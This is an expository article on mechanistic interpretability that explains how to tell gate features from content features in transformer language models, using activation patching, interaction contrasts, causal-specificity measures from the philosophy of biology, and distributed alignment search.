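# Gate features and content features in language models, and the experiments that tell them apart

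## Features, circuits and interventions in a language model

A gate in a language model is an internal signal that determines whether a later computation runs, or which one runs, without determining what that computation is about. A content feature is an internal signal whose value a later computation uses, so changing the value changes what the result is about. For example, a model might receive the false sentence "The capital of France is London", an instruction either to trust or to ignore it, and the question "What is the capital of France?" In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) hypothesised that one internal variable determines whether the answer comes from the supplied text or from memory, and another determines which city it names. If the model is answering from the text, flipping the first variable would change the answer from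 London to Paris. Replacing "London" with "Rome" in the supplied sentence would instead change the answer to Rome, through the second variable. Since both changes produce a different city, a researcher can't tell from the answer alone which variable changed.

Distinguishing gate features from content features is a problem in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations behind a neural network's behaviour. The field's methods depend on the network's structure.

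### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, which is the starting state of the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer reads the stream, computes a result from it and adds that result back in. After any layer, the stream is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers so far have written. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. What one layer writes stays available to later layers unless one of them deletes it.

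An attention head moves information between positions. Its query-key part sets where the head reads, and its value-output part sets what it copies. Write xᵢ for the residual stream at position i. The head compares a query, which it computes from xᵢ, with a key from each position j up to and including i. A softmax function then turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one:

aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ( (xᵢQ) · (xⱼK) / √d )

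The head applies one fixed linear transformation to every xⱼ and adds the weighted sum to the stream at position i:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (xⱼVO)

The model learns the matrices Q, K, V and O in training, and d is the number of dimensions the head works in, often 64 or 128. In the France prompt, a head at the final position that attends to "London" copies information about London to that position, where the answer forms. The query-key part determines whether the head reads from "London", while what it copies depends on the word and on the value-output part.

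The other half of each layer is a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which works on one position at a time. In the plain version, each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream's components and passes it through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The neuron then adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeats a common description of MLPs as key-value memories: a neuron's incoming weights detect a pattern, and its outgoing vector is what the model retrieves when the pattern is present.

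After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The logits at the last position determine the next token. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out that this position is also the only one with access to the whole prompt, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Many experiments therefore intervene there.

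A feature can also act on the logits directly. If its direction lines up with the unembedding vector for "Paris", adding more of the feature raises the "Paris" logit with no further computation. Researchers can easily mistake such an output-promoting feature for a gate feature or a content feature.

### Features and circuits

A feature is a direction or unit in a model's activations (the numbers it computes on a given input) that responds to a recognisable property of the input or of the model's state. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also requires the activation to be causally relevant to the concept. The looser definition is better for comparing the roles of features, because it leaves open what a feature does, if anything.

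The simplest candidate for a feature is a single neuron. But neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction nearly perpendicular to the others. Researchers therefore also look for directions in the residual stream, for example by subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on a contrasting set.

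Dictionary learning extracts many directions at once. A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct an activation vector from a few entries, or latents, in a dictionary with many more entries than the vector has dimensions. A transcoder uses the same kind of dictionary to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it approximates the MLP's computation, while a sparse autoencoder only represents an activation vector in another form.

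None of these methods guarantees that a direction is the only one that represents its concept. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, which researchers can steer with one direction even though the model may also represent it elsewhere, in forms that nobody has found.

A circuit is a small network of such units that produces a particular behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a sparse subgraph of the model's computation. The nodes are neurons or dictionary latents, and the edges are causal influences. The same unit at two token positions counts as two nodes. The definition in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also requires that the circuit be sufficient to reproduce the behaviour "under specified interventions".

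The usual check on a circuit fixes every node outside it at its average value and measures how much of the behaviour remains. A second check fixes the nodes inside the circuit at their averages and lets the rest of the model run normally. Arora and colleagues score both checks on a scale where 0 is the model with every node fixed at its average and 1 is the intact model, so a perfect circuit scores 1 on the first check and 0 on the second. Even a perfect circuit may not show what role each node plays. An edge from "trust the text" to "answer London" could mean that the instruction lets information about London reach the answer, or that it adds to London's score.

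### Four operations

An interchange intervention, also known in the field as activation patching, replaces an activation in one run of the model with the activation that the same site has on another input. The input that supplies the value is the donor, and the input whose run receives it is the recipient. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *pyvene*, a software library for such edits, use "The capital of Spain is" as recipient and "The capital of Italy is" as donor. If the site carries the country and later layers use it, the completion should move from Madrid towards Rome. The swap can cover a whole vector or only its component along one direction. For a direction v of length one, the researcher measures the donor's component q along v and changes the recipient's stream r to

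r′ = r + (q − r·v)v

which leaves everything perpendicular to v as it was.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, and mean ablation sets it to the average over a dataset. Zero ablation is simpler, but zero is not always a neutral value. If a head writes roughly the same vector on every input, later layers may depend on that vector. Deleting it can put the model off-distribution, in a state that no ordinary input produces, so the measured effect may be misleading. Mean ablation carries a similar risk, because the mean of a variable with two settings, such as "text" and "memory", can fall between them, at a value no real prompt would produce.

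Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the residual stream:

r′ = r + αd

The multiple α is the steering strength, and d is now the direction. Steering is convenient because it needs no donor, but α can be set outside the range of values that the feature takes on real text. Che and Li (2026) warn in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* that a large enough edit may activate downstream pathways that the model does not normally use.

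Probing reads a model's activations without intervening on them. A researcher runs the model on labelled examples, records the activations at some site and trains a small classifier, usually a linear one, to predict the label from them. If the classifier succeeds on new examples, the label can be decoded from the activations at that site.

A probe can pick up a pattern that no later layer uses. Wu and colleagues caution that a probe may perform well on representations with no causal relevance to the task, and *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) distinguishes the information that is present from the information that is used.

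Probe accuracy also can't distinguish gate features from content features, even if the model uses every signal that a probe can decode. Suppose that, at the last position of the France prompt, one probe recovers the instruction and another recovers the city, both without error. The instruction signal might switch a route on or off, or it might directly raise the logit of "London" in a dataset where London is always the answer that the text supplies. The instruction probe would be equally accurate in either case, because it measures how the feature's value varies with the input. Gate and content features differ in what happens downstream when that value changes.

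Che and Li distinguish four properties of a feature: association (the feature tracks a concept), control (editing it changes a behaviour), sufficiency (its natural values reproduce the behaviour) and use (the model's own computation depends on it). Probing gives evidence of association, and steering gives evidence of control. Interchange interventions can give evidence about sufficiency and use if the values come from natural inputs. But a gate feature and a content feature could each have all four properties, so showing that a model uses a feature does not show whether it is a gate or a content feature.

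### Where one signal can multiply another

One feature can gate another only where the effect of one signal depends on the value of another. In a transformer, this happens in the attention patterns, the MLPs and the normalisation steps between them. If every layer only added linear functions of the residual stream, changing "London" to "Rome" would shift the logits by the same amount whatever the instruction was.

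In an attention head, the weight aᵢⱼ multiplies the copied vector. Elhage and colleagues isolate the role of these weights with a thought experiment on attention-only models. They run the model once, record every head's attention pattern, and then run it again with those patterns frozen. Leaving normalisation aside, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, so all the interaction between signals must have come through the patterns. An earlier head can therefore influence a later one in two ways. It can change where the later head reads by writing into the directions that head's queries and keys read, or change what the later head copies by writing into the directions its values read.

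A head's attention weights sum to one, so it cannot lower them all at once. To produce almost no output, it has to put its weight on positions from which it copies almost nothing.

Some methods for tracing circuits remove this kind of interaction by design. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build graphs of how features influence one another on a single prompt, freezing the attention patterns so that the influences are additive. The graphs show what information moves between tokens but not what determined the attention patterns that moved it. A variable that acted only by changing which tokens attention heads attend to would have no outgoing edge in such a graph, however much the answer depended on it.

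MLPs offer a second site. Even a plain ReLU neuron can make one signal conditional on another, since a strong negative input holds the neuron at zero whatever else arrives. Many recent models use a gated MLP, which contains an explicit product. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested several versions, and one of them, SwiGLU, is now a standard component of open models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026). It computes

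output = (SiLU(xG) ⊙ xU)D

where G, U and D are matrices and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each neuron thus takes two different weighted sums of the same input, passes one of them through the function SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and multiplies the results. Engineers call the SiLU branch the gate and the other branch the value.

The third site, normalisation, divides the stream by a measure of its overall size before a layer reads it. In RMSNorm, a common form, the divisor is the square root of the average squared component, with a tiny constant added inside the root. Analyses often omit this step because, as Barez and colleagues explain, it amounts to little more than a scalar rescaling for a fixed input. It matters more when someone edits the stream. If a steering vector triples the stream's length, every other signal reaches the next layer at about a third of its former strength.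 This multiplication weakens all the other signals together and cannot pick out one of them.

None of these sites is itself a gating concept such as "answer from the text". *From Approximation to Emergence* calls neurons and attention heads "architectural coordinates" and treats features as hypotheses about the variables a model uses. In a gated MLP, the gate branch need not correspond to a gating feature. SiLU output is close to zero for strongly negative inputs, but for large positive ones it grows almost in step with the input, so the branch scales the value as well as switching it. In that range a neuron's activation is roughly the product of its two weighted sums, and swapping them would change almost nothing. One of Shazeer's variants omits the nonlinear function, so its two branches are exactly interchangeable in the formula. A concept may also enter the gate branch of one neuron and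 the value branch of another.

In attention heads, too, the division between gating and content does not always match the division between the query-key and value-output parts. Suppose the supplied text lists the capitals of ten countries and the question is about France. A head may form a query that contains "France" and match it against the keys of the list. The country then acts entirely through the query-key part, but it works as content, because replacing it with "Italy" would make the answer about Italy.

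## What a gate predicts and what a content feature predicts

Two variables are enough to state the difference between the roles exactly. Let G be a gate, either open (1) or closed (0), and let C be a content feature. The output is

Y(G, C) = f(C) if G = 1, and d if G = 0

Here f is the computation behind the gate, and d is the default response, which the model gives when the gate is closed. In the France prompt, an instruction to trust the supplied text opens G. C is the city that the text gives, f returns that city, and d is Paris, the answer from memory. The question is always about France, so d is constant.

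Take a recipient whose text gives London and a donor whose text gives Rome. The toy model predicts these answers:

| Intervention on the recipient | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|
| Swap in the donor's C, with G open | London | Rome |
| Swap in the donor's C, with G closed | Paris | Paris |
| Swap in the donor's G, with G open in both | London | London |
| Open G in a closed recipient, using an open donor | Paris | London |
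| Remove G, with G open | London | Paris, if removal leaves G closed |
| Remove C, with G open | London | No particular city from the text |
| Remove C, with G closed | Paris | Paris |

Opening G in a closed recipient is the most informative of these interventions. The answer becomes London, the city in the recipient's text, even though the donor's text has Rome. The donor therefore supplied only the open state. If the site had also carried the content, the answer would have been Rome.

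In several rows the predicted result is no change, but a site with no role would also give that result. Seeing no change after swapping G between two open inputs is therefore weak evidence unless opening the gate at the same site also changes the output from Paris to London. Likewise, a swap of C that has no effect in a closed input is informative only if the swap works in an open one.

The predictions in the removal rows are the least definite. Removing G closes the gate only if the ablation writes the value that the model uses for "closed", and the written value may instead fall between the open and closed settings. Removing C leaves the gate open with no city to report, and the model might then answer Paris from memory. In that case, removing G and removing C would give the same answer.

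### The interaction contrast

The two swaps of C can be combined into one number. Let s be the logit of Rome minus the logit of London. The interaction contrast is the effect on s of changing C when G is open, minus the same effect when G is closed:

Δ = [s(1, Rome) − s(1, London)] − [s(0, Rome) − s(0, London)]

Suppose that when the gate is open, s is −6 if the text says London and +6 if it says Rome, and that when the gate is closed, s is −1 for both cities. Then Δ = 12 − 0 = 12. In the toy model, the second bracket is always zero because the closed output does not depend on C, and the first is nonzero as long as f gives different answers for the two cities. Gating therefore implies an interaction. If the two features only added to the score, so that s = u(G) + v(C), both brackets would equal v(Rome) − v(London) and Δ would be zero.

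An interaction does not imply gating, though. Rearranging the terms shows one reason:

Δ = [s(1, Rome) − s(0, Rome)] − [s(1, London) − s(0, London)]

This is the effect of opening G when the text says Rome, minus the effect when it says London. It equals 7 − (−5), which is again 12. The contrast is symmetric, so a researcher can't identify the gate from its value, but can from the separate brackets. Changing C does nothing while G is closed, whereas opening G changes the answer for every city except one that matches the default. If the text said Paris, opening the gate would make no visible difference, so the test needs contents whose answers differ from the default.

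Redundant components interact too. GPT-2 small has a group of attention heads, the name movers, that help it complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Backup heads take over when the name movers are ablated. The backups' effect therefore depends on whether the name movers are working, but removing the name movers leaves much of the behaviour in place instead of producing a default response. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) shows that this interaction can badly distort a ranking of components by effect. Scored alone, the backups had an effect of 0.74 and the name movers only 0.14. After a correction that holds selected downstream components at their original values, so that they can't compensate, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

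The choice of output scale can also create an interaction. Suppose that Rome's logit starts 6 below London's, and that two features each add 4 to it, whether or not the other is active. Rome's logit is then 2 below London's with either feature alone and 2 above with both. Measured in logits, Δ is zero. Measured as the probability of Rome against London, one feature adds about 0.12 when the other is absent and 0.76 when it is present, so Δ is about 0.64. A researcher who records only the printed answer sees Rome when both features are active and London otherwise, which looks like perfect gating. Logits are therefore the safer scale for this test.

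### Mediators and moderators

In causal analysis, a mediator lies on the path from a cause to its effect, while a moderator changes the size of another variable's effect. In the toy model, G mediates the effect of the instruction and C mediates the effect of the supplied text, but G also moderates the effect of C. Finding that a feature is a mediator therefore doesn't show whether it is a gate or a content feature.

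Activation patching usually scores mediators. For a set of components M, an original prompt a and an alternative prompt a′, Vaidyanathan and colleagues define two quantities:

natural indirect effect = Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′))

pure indirect effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′, M(a′))

M(a′) denotes M's values on a′. The natural indirect effect measures how much of the behaviour disappears when M alone takes its alternative values. The pure indirect effect measures how much of the behaviour returns when M alone is restored to its original values.

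Neither score necessarily separates a gate from a content feature. Let a contain the London text and the instruction to trust it, let a′ contain the Rome text and the instruction to ignore it, and let Y be 1 for the answer London and 0 for anything else. Starting from a, patching G gives Paris and patching C gives Rome, so each has a natural indirect effect of 1. Starting from a′, restoring G alone gives Rome and restoring C alone gives Paris, so each has a pure indirect effect of 0. Only restoring both brings London back. The two features differ in which wrong answer appears, but the scores don't reflect this because Y is 0 for both Paris and Rome.

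The choice of prompts also matters. If a and a′ differ only in the city, G has the same value in both, so patching it has no effect. A search for important components using such pairs would miss the gate, no matter how much the answer depends on it.

### Switches and dials in the philosophy of biology

Philosophers of biology have debated a similar distinction between permissive causes, which set off a process whose course other factors determine, and instructive causes, which determine what the process produces. In 1924 Spemann and Mangold transplanted a cluster of cells into a salamander egg and obtained an embryo with two heads. Biologists first supposed that the transplant was an instructive cause, but later experiments showed that the surrounding cells could already form the second head and that the transplant only released this capacity.

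In 2010 the philosopher James Woodward suggested that permissive causes are generally less specific than instructive ones. A cause is specific if it gives fine-grained control over its effect. In Woodward's example of a radio, the on–off switch determines whether anything is audible, and the tuning dial determines which station plays.

Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, proposed a measure of this control, the mutual information between a cause and its effect when an experimenter sets the cause:

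I(Ĉ; Y) = Σ p(ĉ) p(y | ĉ) log₂ [ p(y | ĉ) / p(y) ]

The hat marks a value that the experimenter sets rather than observes, and the sum runs over all values of the cause and the effect. The result measures, in bits, how much setting the cause reduces uncertainty about the effect.

*Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (Calcott, 2017) applies the measure to a radio with eight stations. Silence is the default, so the radio has the same structure as the toy model with eight contents. Suppose G is open half the time, the contents are equally likely, and each produces its own output, different from the default. The default then has probability 1/2 and every other output has probability 1/16. The entropy of the output, a measure of uncertainty about it, is ½ × 1 + 8 × (1/16) × 4 = 2.5 bits.

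Knowing G leaves no uncertainty about the output if the gate is closed and 3 bits if it is open, or 1.5 bits on average. The output's total uncertainty is 2.5 bits, so G carries 2.5 − 1.5 = 1 bit about it. Knowing C leaves 1 bit, because the output is equally likely to be f(C) or the default, so C carries 1.5 bits. This is an average of the 3 bits C carries when G is open and the zero bits it carries when G is closed.

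Which variable carries fewer bits depends on the inputs, so bit counts alone can't identify the gate. If the gate is open with probability p and there are n equally likely contents, the content variable C carries p log₂ n bits and the gate variable G carries −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). With four contents and p = ½, both carry 1 bit. With eight contents and p = ¼, G carries 0.81 bits and C carries 0.75, although the mechanism is the same. Griffiths and colleagues point out that a variable's specificity is not well defined without a probability distribution over its states.

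Calcott proposes a hierarchical analysis instead of comparing averages. It holds the switch fixed, measures the dial's specificity in each switch position, and then treats the switch as a cause of the difference. The dial's specificity is 3 bits in one position and 0 in the other, and the switch carries 1 bit about which of these relationships between dial and sound holds. The interaction contrast has the same form, since it also compares the effect of content across the states of the gate. The hierarchical analysis also has the same symmetry problem. Calcott grants that the radio's causal structure gives no reason to treat the switch, rather than the dial, as the background condition.

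*On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction* (Bourrat 2019) defends the direct comparison but adds a second measure to mutual information. This measure scores how far a relationship is from one-to-one, from 0 for a perfect one-to-one mapping up to 1. A permissive cause should carry fewer bits than an instructive one and score higher on this measure. On the eight-station radio, the switch scores 0.6 and the dial 0.625, so the switch fails the second condition. The switch scores higher than the dial only once the dial has about ten positions, and Bourrat accepts that the distinction loses its appeal below that number. This would be an odd result for a language model, because whether an instruction gates the use of a text should not depend on whether the researcher tests eight cities or ten.

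In reply, Calcott's *Further Clarification on Permissive and Instructive Causes* argues that the biologists' distinction concerns how a simple switch can set off a complex outcome when the complexity comes from elsewhere. Bourrat's *Being Precise about Precision and One-to-One Specificity* contests that reply, including its claim that the radio is too simple a model. Whichever is right about the measures, Calcott's description fits many interventions on language models. For example, a single direction may set off a long, detailed refusal without containing any of the detail.

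Interpretability papers generally don't use this vocabulary, but they share the view of causation behind it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives Woodward's criterion that X directly causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, or its probabilities, while all other variables stay fixed. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) cites the David Lewis paper that Woodward credits for the idea of fine-grained influence.

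The measure most similar to Griffiths and colleagues' is effective information, which *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory* (2020) applies to neural networks. Effective information is the mutual information between interventions that randomise a layer's states and the effects of those interventions. It describes the causal structure of a layer but does not assign roles to individual features.

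*Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses the word "gate" differently. It describes one feature as a gate because steering it produced calm text only under a German prompt, and only in a narrow range of strengths. The two outputs at strength 200 were calm, while those at 400 and 800 were confused. In the toy model's terms, the German context would be the gate, and the steered feature would be the variable whose effect depends on it.

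### Features that promote an output directly

If O is the value of an output-promoting feature and the vector w lists how much each token's score gains per unit of O, then

logits = L(G, C) + O·w

where L(G, C) is what the rest of the model contributes. Leaving the final normalisation aside, O does not interact with G or C on the logits.

A feature that promotes a particular answer, such as "Rome", shares some predictions with both gates and content features. Swapping in a high value from a donor turns London into Rome, just as a content swap would. But the feature also pushes towards Rome when the gate is closed, when changing the content feature C would have no effect. Like a gate, it can move the model from Paris to another answer when switched on, and back to Paris when switched off. But the new answer is Rome even if the recipient's text says London, whereas opening a gate would give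 London.

A feature that promotes the default is much harder to distinguish from a gate. Suppose it raises the score of "Paris" above that of any city in the text. If we call the gate "closed" when this feature is on and "open" when it is off, every swap in the table gives the printed answer that gating predicts. Changing the text doesn't change the printed answer while the feature is on, and turning the feature off makes the model print the recipient's own city.

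The two cases differ in the logits of the answers the model doesn't choose. When a content feature promotes "Paris", changing the text still shifts the Rome-minus-London logit difference by 12, so the interaction contrast is zero. A closed gate would stop the text from affecting that difference, and the contrast would be 12. Researchers who suspect a gate should therefore measure the logit difference between two possible contents, not just how often the model gives the default answer.

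Published interventions often leave this question open. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) recounts an experiment on a one-layer transformer in which holding an Arabic-text feature at a high value made Arabic output more likely. Only the final normalisation and the unembedding follow the MLP in such a model, so any effect an MLP feature has on the next token must be direct. This reasoning doesn't apply to a deep model. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. Holding that feature at ten times its maximum made the model bring every conversation back to the bridge. This establishes a causal effect, but the feature could have been supplying a topic for later layers to write about, directly raising the scores of words about the bridge, or both.

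Even a clean substitution can have more than one explanation. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) asked a version of the model Gemma 2 2B how many pages Mike writes in a year if he sends a 3-page letter to two friends twice a week. Wherever the "Mike" feature was active, they replaced it with a feature for the prefix "aqua". The model wrote about Aquaman and still reached the right answer, 624, which shows that the edit did not disrupt the rest of the computation. A content feature for the letter-writer's name would produce this result, but so would a feature that raised the score of "Aqua" wherever a name was due, after which the model would complete the word. A better test would be a question whose answer depends on who Mike is but does not contain his name.

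Content and output promotion can also occur in sequence. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) traces a link from a feature that marks plural nouns, active on "dogs" in "the dogs that the woman sees", to a feature five layers later, active on "sees", that helps select a plural verb. The noun feature may carry content, since a later component uses its value. The later feature may promote outputs, but confirming this would require measuring its direct effect on the verb logits. Many features may have none of the three roles. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, most of the features that standard sparse autoencoders found had no causal effect on the model's computation.

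### Gates that select among computations

So far the closed state has produced a constant. But if the question can name any country, answering from memory is a computation with its own content. Let Q be that country and m(Q) the capital the model remembers. The gate now selects f(C) or m(Q), and the predictions change accordingly. For a recipient with a question about France and a text that gives London, they are:

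| Intervention | G selects the text | G selects memory |
|---|---|---|
| Change C from London to Rome | London → Rome | Paris → Paris |
| Change Q from France to Germany | London → London | Paris → Berlin |
| Switch G | London → Paris | Paris → London |

Each content feature now has an effect in only one state of the gate. If the donor's question is about Germany, switching only G to memory should still give Paris, because the recipient supplies the country. With eight cities, eight countries, sixteen distinct answers and a gate that selects each route half the time, the output has 4 bits of entropy. G accounts for 1 bit and each content feature for 1.5. Removing G might leave either route running, or a mixture of the two, because the model no longer has a default to return to.

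Gate and content roles are harder to separate when both computations that a gate selects between use the same content. Let C be a country, and let G select either its capital or its language. Changing C from France to Italy changes the output from Paris to Rome in one state of G and from French to Italian in the other, so C affects the output in both states. Any function of two variables can be written as one variable selecting a function of the other, so "capital" could be the setting of a gate or content for a single lookup that takes a country and a relation.

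Calcott built a mechanical example with this structure. A ball enters a box through one of two slots, bounces off pins and lands in one of four buckets. The simulation covered 3,306,664 pin layouts, which produced 5,683 distinct mappings from slots to buckets. The layout carries about 8.2 bits of information about the mapping but only 0.26 about the bucket, while the slot carries 0.67 about the bucket. Calcott calls the pins the instructive cause and calls the slots the permissive cause in layouts where each slot leads reliably to a single bucket. Yet the pins determine which mapping applies, so they fit the definition of a gate, even though they have millions of settings and the slots have two.

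We therefore can't tell from the number of settings whether "capital" and "language" are states of a gate. To show that they are, a researcher would need to find that different components in the model produce the output under each setting. If the same components handle both relations and take the relation as an input, the relation is content.

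## Swapping a feature's value between two inputs

The predictions for the toy model assume that a researcher can change G or C alone. In a real model, nobody knows in advance where either variable is, and an activation copied from another input may carry both. A researcher can still use an interchange intervention to tell the roles apart by choosing inputs for which the two roles would lead to different answers, and writing down the predicted answers before running the swap.

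### Choosing the donor and the recipient

Suppose a researcher suspects that some site in the model carries the instruction to trust or ignore the text about France. A natural first pair of inputs has the same text and question but different instructions. If swapping the site's value changes the answer from Paris to London, the instruction must be responsible, because nothing else differed. The swap doesn't show whether the site holds the open gate or the answer "London", which earlier layers had already picked out in the donor's run, since either would produce the same change.

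A pair that differs only in the city has a similar blind spot. If the donor's text gives Rome and both prompts say to trust the text, the recipient will answer Rome whether the site holds the city as material for later layers or holds a finished answer. Pairs that differ in both respects resolve these ambiguities:

| Recipient (answer before) | Donor | If the site holds the gate | If it holds the text's city | If it holds the finished answer |
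|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore, London (Paris) | Trust, London | London | Paris | London |
| Trust, London (London) | Trust, Rome | London | Rome | Rome |
| Ignore, London (Paris) | Trust, Rome | London | Paris | Rome |
| Trust, London (London) | Ignore, Rome | Paris | Rome | Paris |

A site that carries the gate and the city together would give the same four answers as a site that holds the finished answer.

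Pairs that differ in both instruction and city help only if the researcher checks which city the model names. A typical mistake is to copy a whole activation from a donor with "trust" and Rome into a recipient with "ignore" and London, and count a success whenever the model stops answering from memory. The model answers Rome, and the researcher concludes that the swap opened a gate, although the donor also supplied the city. Similarly, if a researcher uses such pairs to search for a gate direction and rewards the donor's answer, the search will favour directions that also carry the city. It is safer to search with pairs that differ in one factor and then test the result on pairs that differ in both.

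### Choosing the site and the controls

A site is a layer, a component within it and a token position. At the last position, the choice of layer alone can determine the result. Replacing the whole residual stream after the final layer always reproduces the donor's output, because the model computes the logits from that vector. In an early layer, the same replacement may have no effect on the output, because the relevant information hasn't reached that position yet. Swapping a single component or direction in an intermediate layer is more informative about features' roles.

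Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, swapped activations between inputs in a small language model trained to play noughts and crosses. They made 100 pairs of boards that differed only in the position of one opposing piece. The same player was to move on both boards, but each board had a different single best move. Without a swap, the model chose the recipient board's best move in 72 pairs and the donor board's in 10. When they replaced the recipient's residual stream at the answer position in layer 25 of 28 with the donor's, the model chose the donor's best move in 66. The same swap at layers 13, 17 and 21 left behaviour unchanged, so the effect did not come simply from overwriting activations.

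Nagar and Tan also copied activations from a random, unrelated board, which transferred that board's move in only 12 of 100 cases. They conclude that the swap moves specific board content and does not merely disrupt the model. But the number is oddly low, because if the state at layer 25 simply held the chosen move, an unrelated board's move should transfer too. Perhaps the remaining layers still use information about the recipient's board from earlier positions to correct a move that doesn't fit it.

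The expected effect of swapping in a value from an unrelated donor depends on whether the site is being tested as a gate or as content. If the site holds only a gate, any donor in the same gate state should work about as well as a matched one, and the content should still come from the recipient. If the site holds content, the swap should transfer the unrelated donor's content. A researcher who expects every unrelated donor to have no effect would wrongly reject a real gate.

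A swap along one direction also needs a comparison with several random directions of equal size, because their effects can vary widely. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models items such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green" and tried to change which colour the model reported. A steering vector, computed as a difference of averages, changed the answer in 48% of cases. Three random vectors of the same size, tested the same way, gave results between 2% and 57%, so a comparison with only one of them could have made the steering vector look highly effective or worse than chance. Over 20 draws, the random vectors averaged 40% and ranged from 16% to 58%, so the steering vector was no better than a random one.

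The cheapest control is to copy a run's own value back into itself. Any change in the output then reveals a bug.

### Where the instruction enters Llama 3.1

The context-or-memory experiment by Minder and colleagues is an early result, from November 2024, on models now well behind the best ones. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 examples, each with a paragraph supporting a false answer and an instruction to use or ignore that paragraph. They then made three sets of input pairs, each varying one factor.

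In one set, the donor and recipient share the text (London) and the question (France), and only the instruction differs. Minder and colleagues ran these swaps in both directions. In another set, the instruction in both prompts is to ignore the text, but the donor's question is about France and the recipient's is about Italy, so the answers from memory are Paris and Rome. In the third set, the instruction in both prompts is to use the text, which gives London in the donor and Rome in the recipient.

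Minder and colleagues swapped the outputs of attention layers at the last position, because those outputs bring information there from the rest of the prompt. Swapping the residual stream itself had shown the latest layer at which a swap still worked, but not which layers had brought the information in. The model's 32 layers have more than four billion possible subsets, so the search added layers one at a time from the bottom until the donor's answer became readable at some depth with a probability of at least 0.88. It then dropped the lowest layers that weren't needed. If later layers suppressed the answer again, the search swapped those too. They read answers at intermediate depths with a method in which the model itself translates a residual-stream vector into token probabilities.

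When only the instruction differed, swapping layers 12 to 16 was enough to change the answer in either direction. As the table of predictions implies, this result alone can't show whether the swap brought in a gate or an answer. But after a swap from a "use the text" donor, the text's answer stayed improbable until after layer 24, so layers 12 to 16 probably supplied the instruction and later layers retrieved the answer.

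The sets that varied the answers fit this account, but less closely. The text's answer arrived mainly from layer 24 onwards, and the remembered answer mainly between layers 13 and 18. These earlier layers overlap with those that bring in the instruction, so in swaps from text to memory the donor could have supplied some of the answer "Paris" along with the instruction. Transferring either answer effectively required layer 24, and Minder and colleagues suggest that the instruction determines which answer this layer loads.

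In pairs of inputs that differed in the remembered answer, swapping the MLP outputs in every layer raised the probability of the donor's answer to at most 54%, while swapping the attention outputs in only seven layers raised it to 86%.

### Distributed alignment search

Finding the layers does not identify a feature, because the model may represent the instruction along a direction in its 4,096-dimensional residual stream that matches no single neuron. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such directions from the effects of swaps.

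Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, use it on small networks that see some number of demonstration tokens, then a trigger token, and must produce the same number of response tokens. One algorithm for this task has two variables. Count rises by one with each demonstration token and falls by one with each response. Phase records whether the trigger has appeared. In the terms used here, Phase acts as a gate, because it determines whether the network counts up or down, and Count is content. The search has six steps:

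1. Write down the algorithm and its variables.
2. Rotate the activation vector h into new coordinates, z = Qh, where Q is a rotation matrix to be learned. Assign some coordinates of z to Count, some to Phase and the rest to everything else.
3. Swap only the coordinates of one variable and rotate back:

   h′ = Q⁻¹[ (I − D)Qh(recipient) + DQh(donor) ]

D is a diagonal matrix with ones at the chosen coordinates and zeros elsewhere.
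4. Make the same swap in the algorithm to find the target answer. If both inputs are in the response phase, with a Count of 3 in the recipient and 5 in the donor, swapping Count should make the network produce five more response tokens before it stops.
5. Adjust Q by gradient descent so that the network's output after the swap moves towards the target, keeping the network's weights frozen.
6. Score the result by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer, preferably on pairs not used to train Q.

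The rotation makes it possible to swap a variable that is spread across several neurons. Suppose the recipient's activations are (4, 2), the donor's are (1, 3), and the variable is the first neuron's activation minus the second's. Swapping only this difference changes the recipient's activations to (2, 4), so the difference goes from 2 to the donor's −2 while the sum stays at 6. Swapping individual neurons could not produce this result, because neither neuron now has its donor value. For a single direction, the DAS formula reduces to the ordinary swap along that direction.

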